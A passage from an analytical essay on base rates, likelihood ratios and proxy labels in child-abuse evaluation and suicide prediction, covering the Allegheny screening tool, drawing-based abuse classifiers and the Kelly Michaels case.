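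The team's statistical models did worse against the harder comparison group too, people who had died of other causes. Given one random person who died by suicide and one random living person, a model gave the higher risk score to the person who died by suicide 91% to 93% of the time. The figure was 83% when the other person had died of another cause. Researchers call this measure the C index, or the area under the curve. Differences in the data available for each group may explain part of the drop.

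### Which base rate to use

To apply Bayes' rule to a particular child, an evaluator needs the base rate of abuse in a group the child belongs to, and psychologists disagree about which group to use. Faust, Bridges and Ahern (2009) started from a population rate of about 5%. At that rate, even strong evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability of abuse to only 34%. Lyon, Scurich and a different Ahern (2012) replied that children under evaluation were referred for a reason, and that a child's disclosure can have a high likelihood ratio. If the starting rate is 25%, the share of children in whom the forensic clinic's team found evidence of abuse, a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability to 77%.

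Lyon's side has the better argument about which probability to start from. A population rate describes a child picked at random, but evaluators see children who have been referred. The rate among referred children already reflects whatever led to the referral, however, so the evaluator can't count that reason again as evidence. Suppose all the children at a clinic were referred because of sexual behavior, and that this behavior raised their probability of abuse from 5% to 25%. An evaluator who starts from 25% and then counts the sexual behavior as new evidence of the same strength will arrive at 68% without having learned anything new about the child.

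Neither starting figure is very certain. The 25% comes from the team's judgments, some of which are presumably wrong, and the team reached no clear conclusion about another 14% of the children. The population rate depends on the definition of abuse and on age. Bailhache and colleagues cite one estimate that 5% to 10% of girls and up to 5% of boys in high-income countries suffer penetrative sexual abuse at some point in childhood. Including abuse without penetration would raise these figures, but fewer children will have been abused by age four than by the end of childhood.

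In *Base Rates, Multiple Indicators, and Comprehensive Forensic Evaluations*, Everson and Faller (2012) defend sexualized behavior as one sign among several in a comprehensive evaluation, against the claim that it has no significant diagnostic value once evaluators allow for the population base rate. They are right that a low base rate does not make a sign worthless. A likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds wherever they start, so it raises a probability of 5% to about 10%, and one of 50% to 67%. A modest sign can therefore matter if other evidence has already brought the probability close to 50%.

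A harder problem for their position is that the likelihood ratio of sexualized behavior may not be above 1 among the children who reach an evaluator. At the forensic clinic it was about 1, and a sign with that ratio provides almost no information at any base rate. The ratio might be higher at a clinic where fewer children came because of their sexual behavior. Particular behaviors might also be more informative than a total score.

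### When likelihood ratios can be multiplied

We can combine several signs by multiplying the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn, but only if the signs are independent among victims and also among non-victims. For example, victims who have nightmares must be just as likely to wet the bed as victims who don't, and the same must hold among non-victims. If ten signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, met this condition, a child with all ten would have her odds of being a victim multiplied by 1,024, which raises the probability from 5% to 98%.

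Take nightmares again, which 40% of victims and 20% of other children have, and suppose that the same percentages have trouble getting to sleep. If the two problems are independent within each group, 16% of victims and 4% of other children have both, and the combined likelihood ratio is 4. But if children have trouble getting to sleep *because* they are afraid of nightmares, and exactly the same children have both problems, then 40% of victims and 20% of other children have both, the combined ratio is 2, and the second symptom adds no information. The combined ratio is always the first sign's likelihood ratio multiplied by the second sign's likelihood ratio *among children who have the first*, but researchers seldom know that second ratio.

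Adults can also make pieces of evidence dependent on each other. A parent who notices sexual behavior may start asking the child about abuse, and a disclosure that follows is then not independent of the behavior.

The calculation also has to include the signs that a child lacks. If nightmares have the percentages above, their absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. A child with three out of ten such signs has a combined likelihood ratio of 2³ × 0.75⁷, or about 1.07, even if all ten are independent. An evaluator who counts only the three signs present would get 8.

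The twelve-symptom interview's developers measured the accuracy of the total symptom count instead of multiplying likelihood ratios, so their result already accounts for any overlap between symptoms. A naive Bayes classifier, a type of machine learning model, multiplies likelihood ratios as if all signs were independent. It may still rank people in roughly the right order, but overlapping signs push its probabilities too close to 0% or 100%.

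### A Dutch dispute about an injured baby

A Dutch dispute about physical rather than sexual abuse involves two opposite mistakes with base rates. A girl had small bruises on various parts of her body from the age of two weeks, and at two months X-rays showed three healed rib fractures. Her case went to the Dutch Expertise Center for Child Abuse, which advises doctors based on anonymous medical information, without seeing the child. Child protection authorities then placed the girl and her brother in foster care. The children went home after doctors diagnosed their mother with a hereditary connective tissue disorder that causes easy bruising, and after a second opinion that the fractures could date from around birth.

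Van Gemert, Zwinderman and colleagues (2023), in *Child Abuse, Misdiagnosed by an Expertise Center*, accused the center of concluding that abuse was 10 to 100 times likelier than an accidental cause. That would have been a serious error. A likelihood ratio of 10 to 100 means that such injuries are 10 to 100 times likelier if there was abuse. To read it as the odds of abuse is to assume that the odds were even before anyone saw the injuries, which is a base rate of 50%. (Van Gemert and colleagues write that the error implies a base rate of 100%, but at 100% there would be no doubt left for evidence to resolve.)

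In *Comment on van Gemert et al*, Onkenhout, Terlingen and colleagues (2024) replied for the center by quoting its report. The report described the bruises and fractures as "more likely" under a non-accidental cause than under an accident or illness, which on the center's scale means 10 to 100 times more likely. It did not give the probability of abuse. The center leaves that judgment to the doctor who asked, because it sees only the medical findings and other people know the family.

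This defends the report's logic well, but its usefulness less well. Onkenhout and colleagues accept that non-statisticians find Bayes' rule difficult, and a doctor or judge who reads "10 to 100 times more likely" can easily make the mistake that van Gemert and colleagues describe. A few examples would make that mistake less likely. With a likelihood ratio of 10, a starting probability of 1% becomes 9%, and one of 50% becomes 91%. With a ratio of 100, they become 50% and 99%.

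Van Gemert and colleagues made the opposite mistake in their own calculation. They estimated that authorities identify physical abuse in 0.09% to 0.26% of Dutch infants each year, multiplied this by a likelihood ratio of at most 5 for the bruises, and got a probability of abuse of at most 1.3%. But a likelihood ratio has to come from the same population as the base rate, and this one came from a study of children whom doctors were already assessing for suspected abuse. The study compared 107 infants judged to be victims with 30 judged not to be, so the base rate in that group was 78%. Something had also worried a doctor about the other 30 infants, and many of them had bruises. Bruises are presumably much rarer among two-month-old babies in general, so the likelihood ratio for the general population is probably much higher than 5.

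Using 78% for this girl would also be wrong. The judgments behind that figure may have relied partly on bruises, and the family's own doctor had no concerns about abuse, according to van Gemert and colleagues. Information like the doctor's view belongs in the odds before the evidence, and can lower or raise them.

Van Gemert and colleagues used a likelihood ratio of zero for the rib fractures, reasoning that abuse would also have bruised the girl's chest. Onkenhout and colleagues point out that a ratio of zero means abused babies never have broken ribs.

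In *Reply to Onkenhout et al* (2024), van Gemert, Vlaming and colleagues multiplied the center's own likelihood ratio of 10 to 100 by a Dutch rate of 0.0029, got 0.029 to 0.29, and called the result virtually negligible. These numbers are odds, equivalent to probabilities of about 3% to 22%. At the upper end, that is a one in five chance that someone is breaking a baby's ribs, which is not negligible. The Dutch rate also covers children of all ages, and Onkenhout and colleagues say that physical abuse is much more common in the first year of life.

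### Suicide prediction

In cases of suspected abuse, it is usually impossible to check such probabilities afterwards. But authorities record deaths and their causes, with some mistakes, so researchers can measure how often a prediction of suicide comes true. They have done so on a very large scale.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the models flagged 45% of those who later died by suicide and 5% of the others. At a base rate of 0.7% a year, the positive predictive value (the share of flags that were correct) was 6%. For self-harm treated in hospital, the models caught about the same share of cases, but the positive predictive value was 17% because self-harm is more common.

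The pooled likelihood ratio for suicide was 9.9, which is better than that of the twelve-symptom interview. Spittal and colleagues calculated what a model with a ratio of 10 would achieve over a year in different populations:

| Outcome and population | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
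| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Individual studies can look much worse than the pooled average. A model for American outpatients that Simon and colleagues published in 2018 flagged 48% of the suicides that occurred within 90 days of a visit, and its likelihood ratio was 11. But suicides were so rare that only about one flag in 300 was followed by one within that time.

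The choice of comparison group also matters. Pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in studies that selected people who had harmed themselves and compared them with a separate group who had not, but 46% in studies that followed whole groups. The two sets of studies tested different models, so the design may not explain the whole gap.

Belsher and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019. Most models that predicted suicide deaths had a positive predictive value of 1% or less, despite respectable overall accuracy. Spittal and colleagues conclude that machine learning has not done better than the older questionnaires.

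Clinicians also tend to need predictions for periods much shorter than a year. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient wants to know about the next few days, when the base rate is tiny. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, modeled this for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, with a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. The positive predictive value was 1.28% over one year, 0.15% over one week and 0.02% over one day, which meant about 4,600 false alarms for each correct one-day prediction. Some false alarms involve patients who die later, since a patient who dies after three months counts as a false positive for a one-week prediction.

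The model assumes that accuracy is the same for every time window, but methods designed for short-term prediction may do better. *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (FAS Current, 2026) reports that a team under the psychologist Matthew Nock surveyed high-risk adults and adolescents by smartphone and forecast 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened. This sensitivity is much higher than that of the pooled models. Attempts among high-risk people are also far more common than deaths in the general population, which raises the positive predictive value. But we can't work out from sensitivity alone how many warnings were false. If 1% of the participants attempted suicide in a given week and the method wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, 7% of its warnings would be right.

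Rarity raises the likelihood ratio a model needs, but it does not cap the model's accuracy. For half of all flags to be right at a base rate of 0.01%, a model needs a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, so it could wrongly flag at most one person in 10,000. Teismann and colleagues cite a hypothetical test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, far better than any existing method. If it were used on all Americans, only 1.3% of its positive results would be right. Better models could reduce false alarms, but some of the information they need may not exist yet when they make the prediction. Suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours, and in surveys that Teismann and colleagues cite, 11% to 17% of people who had attempted suicide reported neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand.

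*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 167 models and calls blanket criticism of their performance "not evidence-based". Models tested on new groups of patients had a median C index of 0.81, about as good as models that doctors use in heart disease. The C index measures how often a model gives a higher risk score to a person who had the outcome than to one who did not. Because this comparison does not depend on the base rate, a model can score well on it even when nearly all its flags are false.

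Seyedsalehi and colleagues put more weight on calibration, whether the stated risks are correct. If a model gives 1,000 people a 1% risk, about 10 of them should die. A well-calibrated model therefore gives the correct risk for the people it flags, even when 99% of them survive. But researchers had checked calibration for only 9% of the models during development, and had tested only 14 of the 167 on new patients. The review recommends five models for further testing, including ones by Simon and colleagues. Simon's models for suicide deaths overstated the risk two- to fourfold among the 0.5% of patients with the highest scores, the people a hospital would be most likely to act on.

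The two reviews agree that a 1% risk of death within three months is far above average, and that almost everyone with that risk will survive. Spittal and colleagues object to using such an estimate to decide who gets treatment, because more than half of the people who die would be in the group that gets less. They would offer an assessment and aftercare to every patient who comes to a hospital after self-harm. Seyedsalehi and colleagues answer that services can't give everything to everyone, and that without a model, clinicians ration care by their own judgment. In one meta-analysis that Teismann and colleagues describe, clinicians had rated 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves as not at risk. A positive predictive value of 1% may well be enough for deciding who gets an extra phone call, but it is far too low to justify locking someone in a ward.

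## What a model learns from substitute labels

Researchers can check suicide predictions against death records, but child abuse has no equivalent record, so developers have to train abuse classifiers on proxy labels. An obvious choice is *substantiation*, a professional's decision that an allegation has enough support to act on. Without physical evidence, this decision often depends mainly on whether the professional believes the child. A model trained on such decisions learns to predict them, including the wrong ones.

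### How often evaluators are wrong

Herman (2005), in *Improving decision making in forensic child sexual abuse evaluations*, estimated from earlier research that at least 24% of substantiation decisions are wrong, counting both false positives and false negatives. Disagreement between evaluators is enough to set a minimum error rate, even when no one knows which allegations are true. If ten evaluators study the same case and seven substantiate it, three are wrong if the abuse occurred and seven are wrong if it didn't, so at least three are wrong either way. This minimum leaves out every mistake that all the evaluators share.

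A 2010 study estimated error rates for 110 psychologists, physicians, social workers and others who take part in these evaluations. The median false positive rate, the share of false allegations a professional would substantiate, was 18%. The median false negative rate, the share of true allegations a professional would fail to substantiate, was 36%. Estimated false positive rates for individuals ranged from 0% to 83%.

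The researchers inferred the error rates from what these professionals told them, without comparing anyone's decisions with the facts. They asked what share of allegations the professionals substantiated and how likely the allegations they saw were to be true. In a simplified example, an evaluator thinks that half the allegations she sees are 90% likely to be true and the other half 30% likely, and she substantiates half of them. If she picks the likelier half, then out of 100 allegations she substantiates 45 true ones and 5 false ones, and turns down 15 true ones and 35 false ones. Her false positive rate is 5/40, or 12.5%, and her false negative rate is 15/60, or 25%.

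This assumes her probabilities are accurate. If only 70% of the allegations she considers 90% likely are true, 15 of the 50 she substantiates are false, and both of her error rates are 30%. The published medians are therefore too low if professionals are overconfident about the cases they substantiate, and the survey can't show whether they are.

Some of the disagreement comes from what evaluators believe before they see a case. In *Forensic child sexual abuse evaluations*, Everson and Sandoval (2011) gave 1,106 professionals a questionnaire about three attitudes: fear of missing real abuse, fear of substantiating false allegations, and skepticism toward children's reports. Of these, 605 also rated the credibility of an allegation in one of three exercises.

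| Exercise | Participants | Case material | Variation in ratings that attitudes explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case vignettes | 239 | Four cases, one page each | 24% |
| Mock evaluation | 114 | Up to 30 packets of records on one case | 12% |
| Record review | 252 | Eight-page summary of one case | 6% |

These percentages show that people with the same evidence reach different conclusions partly because of who they are. They are not error rates, since an attitude can push a rating toward the truth as well as away from it. Attitudes mattered most when the professionals knew least about the case. Having less information may explain this, but the people who read the vignettes were also less experienced, and adding up ratings of four cases makes a consistent leaning easier to detect.

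Everson and Sandoval found, contrary to their expectations, that child protection workers were more worried about substantiating false allegations than any other group, and were among the most skeptical of children. In a preliminary analysis, about one in four of these workers thought that most adolescents who disclose sexual abuse are lying or making a false report. Victim advocates were at the opposite extreme on both attitudes. If these two groups decided the same 1,000 cases, their labels would differ, and so would models trained on those labels.

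Herman argued that professionals should not substantiate abuse without hard evidence, such as a confession, photographs or a definitive medical finding. In *Reliability of Professional Judgments in Forensic Child Sexual Abuse Evaluations*, Everson, Sandoval and colleagues (2012) replied that scientists had not settled whether judgments based on softer evidence are fundamentally unreliable. They also warned that Herman's reforms could damage child protection and the prosecution of abusers.

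They have a good case on both points. Most studies of disagreement gave professionals a written summary or a recorded interview, whereas a real evaluator can ask for more records or talk to the child again. That may well make real decisions more consistent, though Everson and Sandoval noted that it may also make them less consistent, because evaluators then choose which questions to ask and which records to read. Most sexual abuse leaves no hard evidence, so requiring it would turn most true allegations into false negatives. It would not produce good training data either. Nearly all the positive labels would be right, but a model would learn from them what abuse looks like when the abuser confessed or took photographs.

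But evaluators could agree more than Herman thought and still be wrong. The 18% and 36% are best treated as plausible values for working out consequences, not as measurements.

### What label errors do to a model

With those rates, 1,000 allegations of which half are true would get these labels:

| | True allegations | False allegations | Total | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantiated | 320 | 90 | 410 | 22% |
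| Not substantiated | 180 | 410 | 590 | 31% |

The share of wrong labels depends on the base rate. If three quarters of the allegations are true, 9% of the positive labels and 57% of the negative ones are wrong. If one quarter are true, the figures are 46% and 13%.

Bad labels do surprisingly little harm if the errors are random. Let p be the probability that a child with certain characteristics is a victim. The probability that this child gets a positive label is then

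0.64p + 0.18(1 − p) = 0.18 + 0.46p

The chance that a child gets a positive substitute label rises steadily with p, the chance that the child is a victim, so a model with enough data would still rank children in the right order. Its probabilities would be off, because it would give 64% to a child who is certainly a victim and 18% to one who certainly isn't, but a developer who knew the labels' error rates could convert them back to estimates of p.

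Evaluators' errors are unlikely to be random, though. If evaluators tend to disbelieve children who describe abuse calmly, they will label many calm victims negative, and the model will treat calmness as evidence against abuse. Collecting more labels from the same evaluators only lets the model reproduce their mistake more precisely.

Testing the model against the same evaluators' decisions won't expose this either. Three hypothetical models, applied to the 1,000 allegations above, illustrate the problem. The first reproduces every decision the evaluators made, including the wrong ones. The second has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the evaluators' mistakes. The third is always correct.

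| Model | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the evaluators | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right 90% of the time | 90% | 68% | 72% | 66% |
| Never wrong | 100% | 73% | 78% | 69% |

A developer who relied on the measured figures would choose the worst of the three models. No real model would copy the evaluators perfectly, but training pushes models in that direction because it rewards agreement with the labels. A final test on held-out cases is good practice, but it can't detect errors that the training and test labels share. Statisticians can sometimes correct the measured figures, but only by making assumptions about how the errors are related.

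### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Developers can use an official event as the label instead of relying on opinions about whether abuse happened. The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, the tool calculates a score from 1 to 20, which staff consider when deciding whether to investigate. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare*, the score draws on the family's earlier contacts with child welfare and on records from courts, the jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health services and the child's birth.

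The tool does not cover the most serious allegations. Pennsylvania requires the county to investigate every report under the state's child abuse law, so staff use the score only for other reports, such as those of neglect, truancy or drug use by parents. These made up 79% of all reports in 2017.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says its screening tool predicts safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the score estimates the likelihood of harm. Harm is the target state, but removal is the label, and either can happen without the other. A child whose stepfather beats her may stay at home because he moves out, and a child whose coach abuses her will usually stay with her parents. Judges also sometimes remove children who would have been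 safe at home. Whether they do so depends partly on the caseworker, the family's lawyer and what is already in the file.

The input data make this worse. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected that the county has far more data on families who use public services. A mother's treatment at a publicly funded drug clinic appears in the county's data, while treatment she pays for privately may not. If caseworkers and judges also scrutinize poor families more closely, a model can predict removals well partly by detecting poverty.

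The developers have a reasonable defense of using removal as the label. The original tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again. They dropped that label from the second version because it was less strongly linked to serious abuse and neglect, according to their report *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). That was surely an improvement, because an angry neighbor can report a family, but removing a child requires a judge's order.

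They also tested the score against hospital treatment for injuries, which child welfare staff do not decide. Their 2020 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* found that children with high scores had received hospital treatment for injuries, including injuries from abuse, more often than children with low scores. This is the best evidence that the tool detects something about children's safety and not just the agency's habits. How much it detects is less clear, because poverty raises the risk of accidents too, and a doctor deciding whether an injury came from abuse may know about the family's history.

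The county's own evaluation, *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), is less helpful on this question. It covers about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced and 34,000 from after. The evaluators counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then opened a case or received another report about the child within two months. By this standard, accuracy improved for the children whom staff chose to investigate. It may have fallen slightly for the others, according to the full report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). But opening a case is another decision by the agency, so the evaluation mostly measured whether its staff agreed with each other at two stages. An ethics review cited by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services found the tool appropriate because it was more accurate than the alternatives,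 but that conclusion also depends on removal being the right thing to predict.

Outside audits have focused on race and disability. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University calculated that following the score alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, compared with 9 points under the staff's actual decisions. In 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group criticized several of the developers' choices, including the use of jail and behavioral health records. A parent's jail record may raise the family's score for years, whatever the parent does now. The same year, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against parents with disabilities.

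Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) found that the tool had reduced racial disparities, both in decisions to investigate and in removals after an investigation. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool. Their result is compatible with Cheng's because Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the score with the score alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with staff who did not have it. Staff and score together may well treat Black and white families more equally than either would alone. Neither study shows whether the county now finds more of the children who are in danger. A gap can narrow because staff investigate fewer Black children who are safe or because they overlook more who are in danger. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know which children were in danger, and removal was used as a substitute label for exactly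 that.

Investigation was the default for the highest scores, but staff followed that default only 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how they treat such scores. Caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones, but rarely changed their decisions to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on history and lacked context. Both faults are reasonable to expect in a model trained on an agency's past decisions, though caseworkers would probably also make these criticisms when the score was right.

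### Self-declared diagnoses

A label can also produce a bad model even when it is right about everyone who has it. Researchers who want to detect mental illness from social media often can't get medical records, so they search for people who announce a diagnosis. They use someone who writes "I was diagnosed with schizophrenia last year" as a positive example and random users as negative examples.

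Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues tested substitute labels for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019). They trained models on three kinds of positive examples: people who followed accounts about the illness, people who said they had a diagnosis, and people whose statements of a diagnosis had been judged genuine by clinicians. The models did well on new people with the same kind of label but poorly on patients whom doctors had diagnosed with schizophrenia.

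People who publicly announce a diagnosis are comfortable talking about their illness, and some campaign about it. Many other patients tell hardly anyone, and some don't believe they are ill. A model can therefore separate the announcers from random users by detecting people who write about mental health, which doesn't help it find a patient who never mentions it. Having clinicians review the announcements didn't solve this, because they can remove jokes and false claims but can't add the patients who kept quiet.

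Some of the drop may have occurred simply because the training posts came from Twitter and the patients' posts from Facebook, and people write differently on the two sites. But such a model would also face a change of setting if it were deployed in a clinic.

### Looking for abuse in drawings

Sexual abuse is often secret, so the victims a detector is meant to find are the least likely to be in its training data. In *Can artificial intelligence achieve human-level performance?*, Kissos, Goldner and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to recognize victims from drawings they had made of themselves, although earlier research had found no dependable signs of abuse in drawings. They reported 72% accuracy, 80% precision and 79% recall on the test set. Human experts did 16 percentage points better.

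These figures are less impressive than they look because most of the drawings in the test set must have come from victims. Let v be the victims' share. The network correctly flagged 0.79v of all the drawings. Since 80% of its flags were right, it wrongly flagged a quarter as many, about 0.20v. It also missed 0.21v. The errors add up to about 0.41v, and an accuracy of 72% means that they must equal 28%, so v is about 69%.

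If all three figures describe the same test set, a program that called every drawing a victim's would have been right 69% of the time, three points less than the network. The network's specificity was about 57%, and it was about 1.8 times as likely to flag a victim's drawing as another child's (its likelihood ratio). In a school of 1,000 children, 5% of them victims, it would flag about 40 victims and 410 other children, so about 9% of the flagged children would be victims.

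Lupariello, Sussetto and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Child Abuse and Neglect*, give different results for the same study, with 69% accuracy, 70% sensitivity and 68% specificity on 400 drawings classed as abuse and 411 classed as non-abuse. These results may come from an earlier stage of validation. With them, the share of correct flags at a base rate of 5% rises only to about 10%. Lupariello and colleagues reviewed seven studies of AI and child abuse and rated the risk of bias as high in all of them. In the study of drawings, the researchers split a single collection at random into training and test sets, so they did not test the network on children from anywhere else.

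All of these figures also depend on how the researchers knew who had been abused. Other accounts of the project suggest that they knew the abuse status of only one of the groups. *Artificial Intelligence Systems for Identifying Sexual Abuse through Self-Figure Drawing*, by Lev-Wiesel and Zaneti, describes 771 drawings by victims and 606 by people whose abuse status was unknown, and counts the 606 as "non-abuse". Rachel Lev-Wiesel, of the University of Haifa, is also an author of the 2020 paper.

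*Researchers Are Using AI to Detect Sexual Abuse* (2019), an appeal for more drawings published by the charity Jewish Community Watch, describes an earlier test of an AI system on 500 drawings by victims and 500 by people who had not been abused "as far as was known". The system flagged 76% of the victims and 36% of the others. The appeal presents the 36% as a good result because it is similar to the estimated prevalence of abuse.

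This reasoning doesn't work because a program that flagged 36% of drawings at random would match the prevalence equally well. Some of the flagged people may have been undisclosed victims, but the total can't show how many. If 20% of the comparison group were victims and the system caught 76% of them, it must also have flagged 26% of the non-victims to reach 36% overall. Counting the flagged people as hidden victims also means no false positive can count against the system.

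Hidden victims in the comparison group are a problem for training as well. The network learns to separate known victims from everyone else, including the undisclosed victims the project wanted to find. Known victims may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to abuse, such as having been in therapy or having made their drawings with different pencils in a different room.

The two groups of drawings may also have differed in the share made by girls. Kissos and colleagues also trained a network to tell male from female drawings, and it was right 88% of the time. If 80% of the victims' drawings and 50% of the others came from girls, a network that detected sex this well, and labeled every drawing it attributed to a girl as a victim's, would be 61% accurate on groups of equal size without detecting abuse at all. The study's groups may have been better balanced, but Lupariello and colleagues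 found no information in it about the children's ages or sexes.

The project wanted to reach 95% accuracy and asked the public for thousands more drawings. Anima.ey, the company developing the system with the university, stopped operating in June 2023, according to the company database Startupim. Lev-Wiesel continued to study drawings, using a better way to identify victims. In *Use of Self-Figure Drawing as an Assessment Tool for Child Abuse* (Jaroenkajornkij, Lev-Wiesel and Binson, 2022), 1,707 Thai schoolchildren filled in an anonymous questionnaire about abuse. Some victims will have denied it even anonymously, but the researchers asked every child the same questions.

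Newer systems often don't address what happened to the child. *From Visual Perception to Deep Empathy* (2025) uses large AI models to interpret drawings of a house, a tree and a person, and reports a similarity of about 0.75 between the models' interpretations and 307 expert interpretations. This score measures how well the models imitate experts. If the experts overinterpret heavy shading, a model that repeats the error gets a higher score.

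Koli and Jely (2026), in *Explainable AI for Screening Abuse-Related Trauma in Bangladeshi Children*, thought it wrong to collect data from child victims for an unproven prototype, so they generated 500 imaginary cases. They gave the traumatized children in these cases higher rates of supposed warning signs in their drawings. A classifier using only the drawings reached a C index of 0.77, and one combining drawings, questionnaires and text reached 0.87. Koli and Jely acknowledge that these results show the software can recover a difference they put into the data, and warn that it could perform near chance on real children.

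Their treatment of drawings is harder to defend. They cite a review which found that drawings could not reliably reveal abuse, and a study in which neural networks failed to predict depression from 4,196 children's drawings, so they give drawings a weight of only 20%. But they also put a child in the high-risk group if any one source gives a very high score, so an alarming drawing can trigger a referral by itself.

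A large study in Argentina assessed real children, but its reference standard was not independent of the test. *Enhancing Detection of Child Maltreatment and Neglect* (Sidders, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) tested drawings, a questionnaire and a teacher's checklist on more than 1,000 pupils in five schools. Psychologists then assessed the children at length and found signs of maltreatment or neglect in about 35%. The drawings had identified 25.5% of the children with these signs. More than half of the children each method flagged had such signs. In two of the schools, the methods found 38 cases in addition to the 22 that staff already knew about.

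The psychologists' assessment included interviews, play sessions and more drawings, including the house, tree and person. A child who draws one gloomy picture will probably draw another, so a psychologist who sees gloomy pictures as signs of maltreatment may confirm the suspicion raised by the first picture even if no one has harmed the child. Some of the 38 new cases are probably real, but the psychologists would have had to reach their conclusions without using drawings to find out how many the first drawings helped detect.

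## How one suspicion comes to look like many confirmations

A *confirmation cascade* is a chain of judgments in which earlier judgments influence later ones, but people count each as independent support. The Argentine psychologists produced a short one if they let one drawing confirm another. In a longer cascade, a teacher's worry can pass through an interviewer and a therapist to a court, and seem better supported at each stage although nobody has learned anything new.

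Suppose a child has a 5% probability of being a victim of abuse. A teacher reports sexualized play, an interviewer concludes that someone has abused the child, and a therapist agrees. Suppose each of these three pieces of evidence alone has a likelihood ratio of 5. If they are independent among victims and among non-victims, together they multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, from 0.053 to 6.6, which raises the probability to 87%.

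Now suppose the interviewer has read the teacher's report and always agrees with it, and the therapist always agrees with the interviewer. Both will conclude that every child the teacher reports is a victim, whether or not the child is one. Among those children, their opinions have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability that a reported child is a victim stays at 21%.

| | After the teacher | After the interviewer | After the therapist |
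|---|---|---|---|
| Independent opinions (ratio of 5 each) | 21% | 57% | 87% |
| Partly dependent (later ratios of 1.5) | 21% | 28% | 37% |
| Pure echoes (later ratios of 1) | 21% | 21% | 21% |

The file contains the same three opinions in every row. To tell which row applies, a reader would have to know what each person had heard before forming an opinion. Most real cases probably fall in the middle, because an interviewer usually learns something from the child.

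### The Kelly Michaels case

The prosecution of Margaret Kelly Michaels is one of the best-documented cascades. She was the New Jersey daycare worker whose trial included expert testimony about Summit's syndrome. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's decision in *State of New Jersey v. Margaret Kelly Michaels* (1994) describes how the case began. In April 1985 a nurse took a four-year-old boy's temperature rectally, and he said, "this is what my teacher does to me at nap time at school." He could have been describing abuse or a teacher taking his temperature, or he could have been confused.

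His mother asked him more questions, and he said that Michaels had done the same to a classmate and had hurt two children. She did not tell the doctor about his remarks, so the doctor did not look for injuries. Michaels had worked at the daycare center for seven months without a complaint, supervising naps in a room with only a vinyl curtain between it and another class. According to the prosecution, parents and teachers had noticed changes in the children's behavior during those months. But parents who have just heard about a suspected abuser are likely to remember nightmares that had seemed unimportant, so such memories are hardly independent of the suspicion.

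The suspicion then shaped the interviews. The investigator who conducted most of them called an interview "the beginning of the healing process", which assumes that the child has something to heal from. The court had transcripts for 34 children, and investigators had asked 29 of them questions that suggested sexual acts had happened. They told 15 children that Michaels was in jail because she had done bad things to children, and told 17 that other children had already accused her. They praised children who accused her, showed disapproval when children denied abuse, and gave toy police badges to those who cooperated. None of the children described sexual abuse when simply asked what they remembered.

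In early June, prosecutors charged Michaels with abusing three boys, and by the end of July the charges covered twenty children. At the trial, jurors heard the children's statements, accounts of their changed behavior, and the expert's testimony about that behavior. All three may have depended on the same early suspicion, even though they looked like separate kinds of evidence. Nobody can now tell how much they depended on it, because investigators did not record about half of the earliest interviews and destroyed some of the notes.

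Michaels received a 47-year sentence. After an appeals court overturned her conviction, the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled that prosecutors could retry her only if they first showed, by clear and convincing evidence, that the children's statements were still reliable. The court found a lack of training and too much zeal, but no deliberate bad faith. Prosecutors dropped the charges in December 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sex Abuse Charges Dropped Against Day-Care Teacher*.

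We cannot tell from the outcome what the boy meant. If Michaels had abused him, the interviews would have ruined the evidence of that too.

The ruling also requires defendants in later cases to produce some evidence of suggestive or coercive questioning, after which the prosecution must prove that the statements are reliable. *Child Witness and Presumption of Authenticity After State v. Michaels* objects that this creates a new barrier for child witnesses. Children's statements can still be admitted, as in a case appealed in New Jersey in 2023, where a judge admitted one after finding that the detective had used none of the practices from the Michaels case.

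### Experiments with suggestive interviews

Older experiments mostly tested how children respond to a single misleading question. The *Amicus Brief for the Case of State of New Jersey v. Michaels* (1994) described newer experiments that combined bribes, threats, repeated questions and stereotypes, as real interviewers sometimes do.

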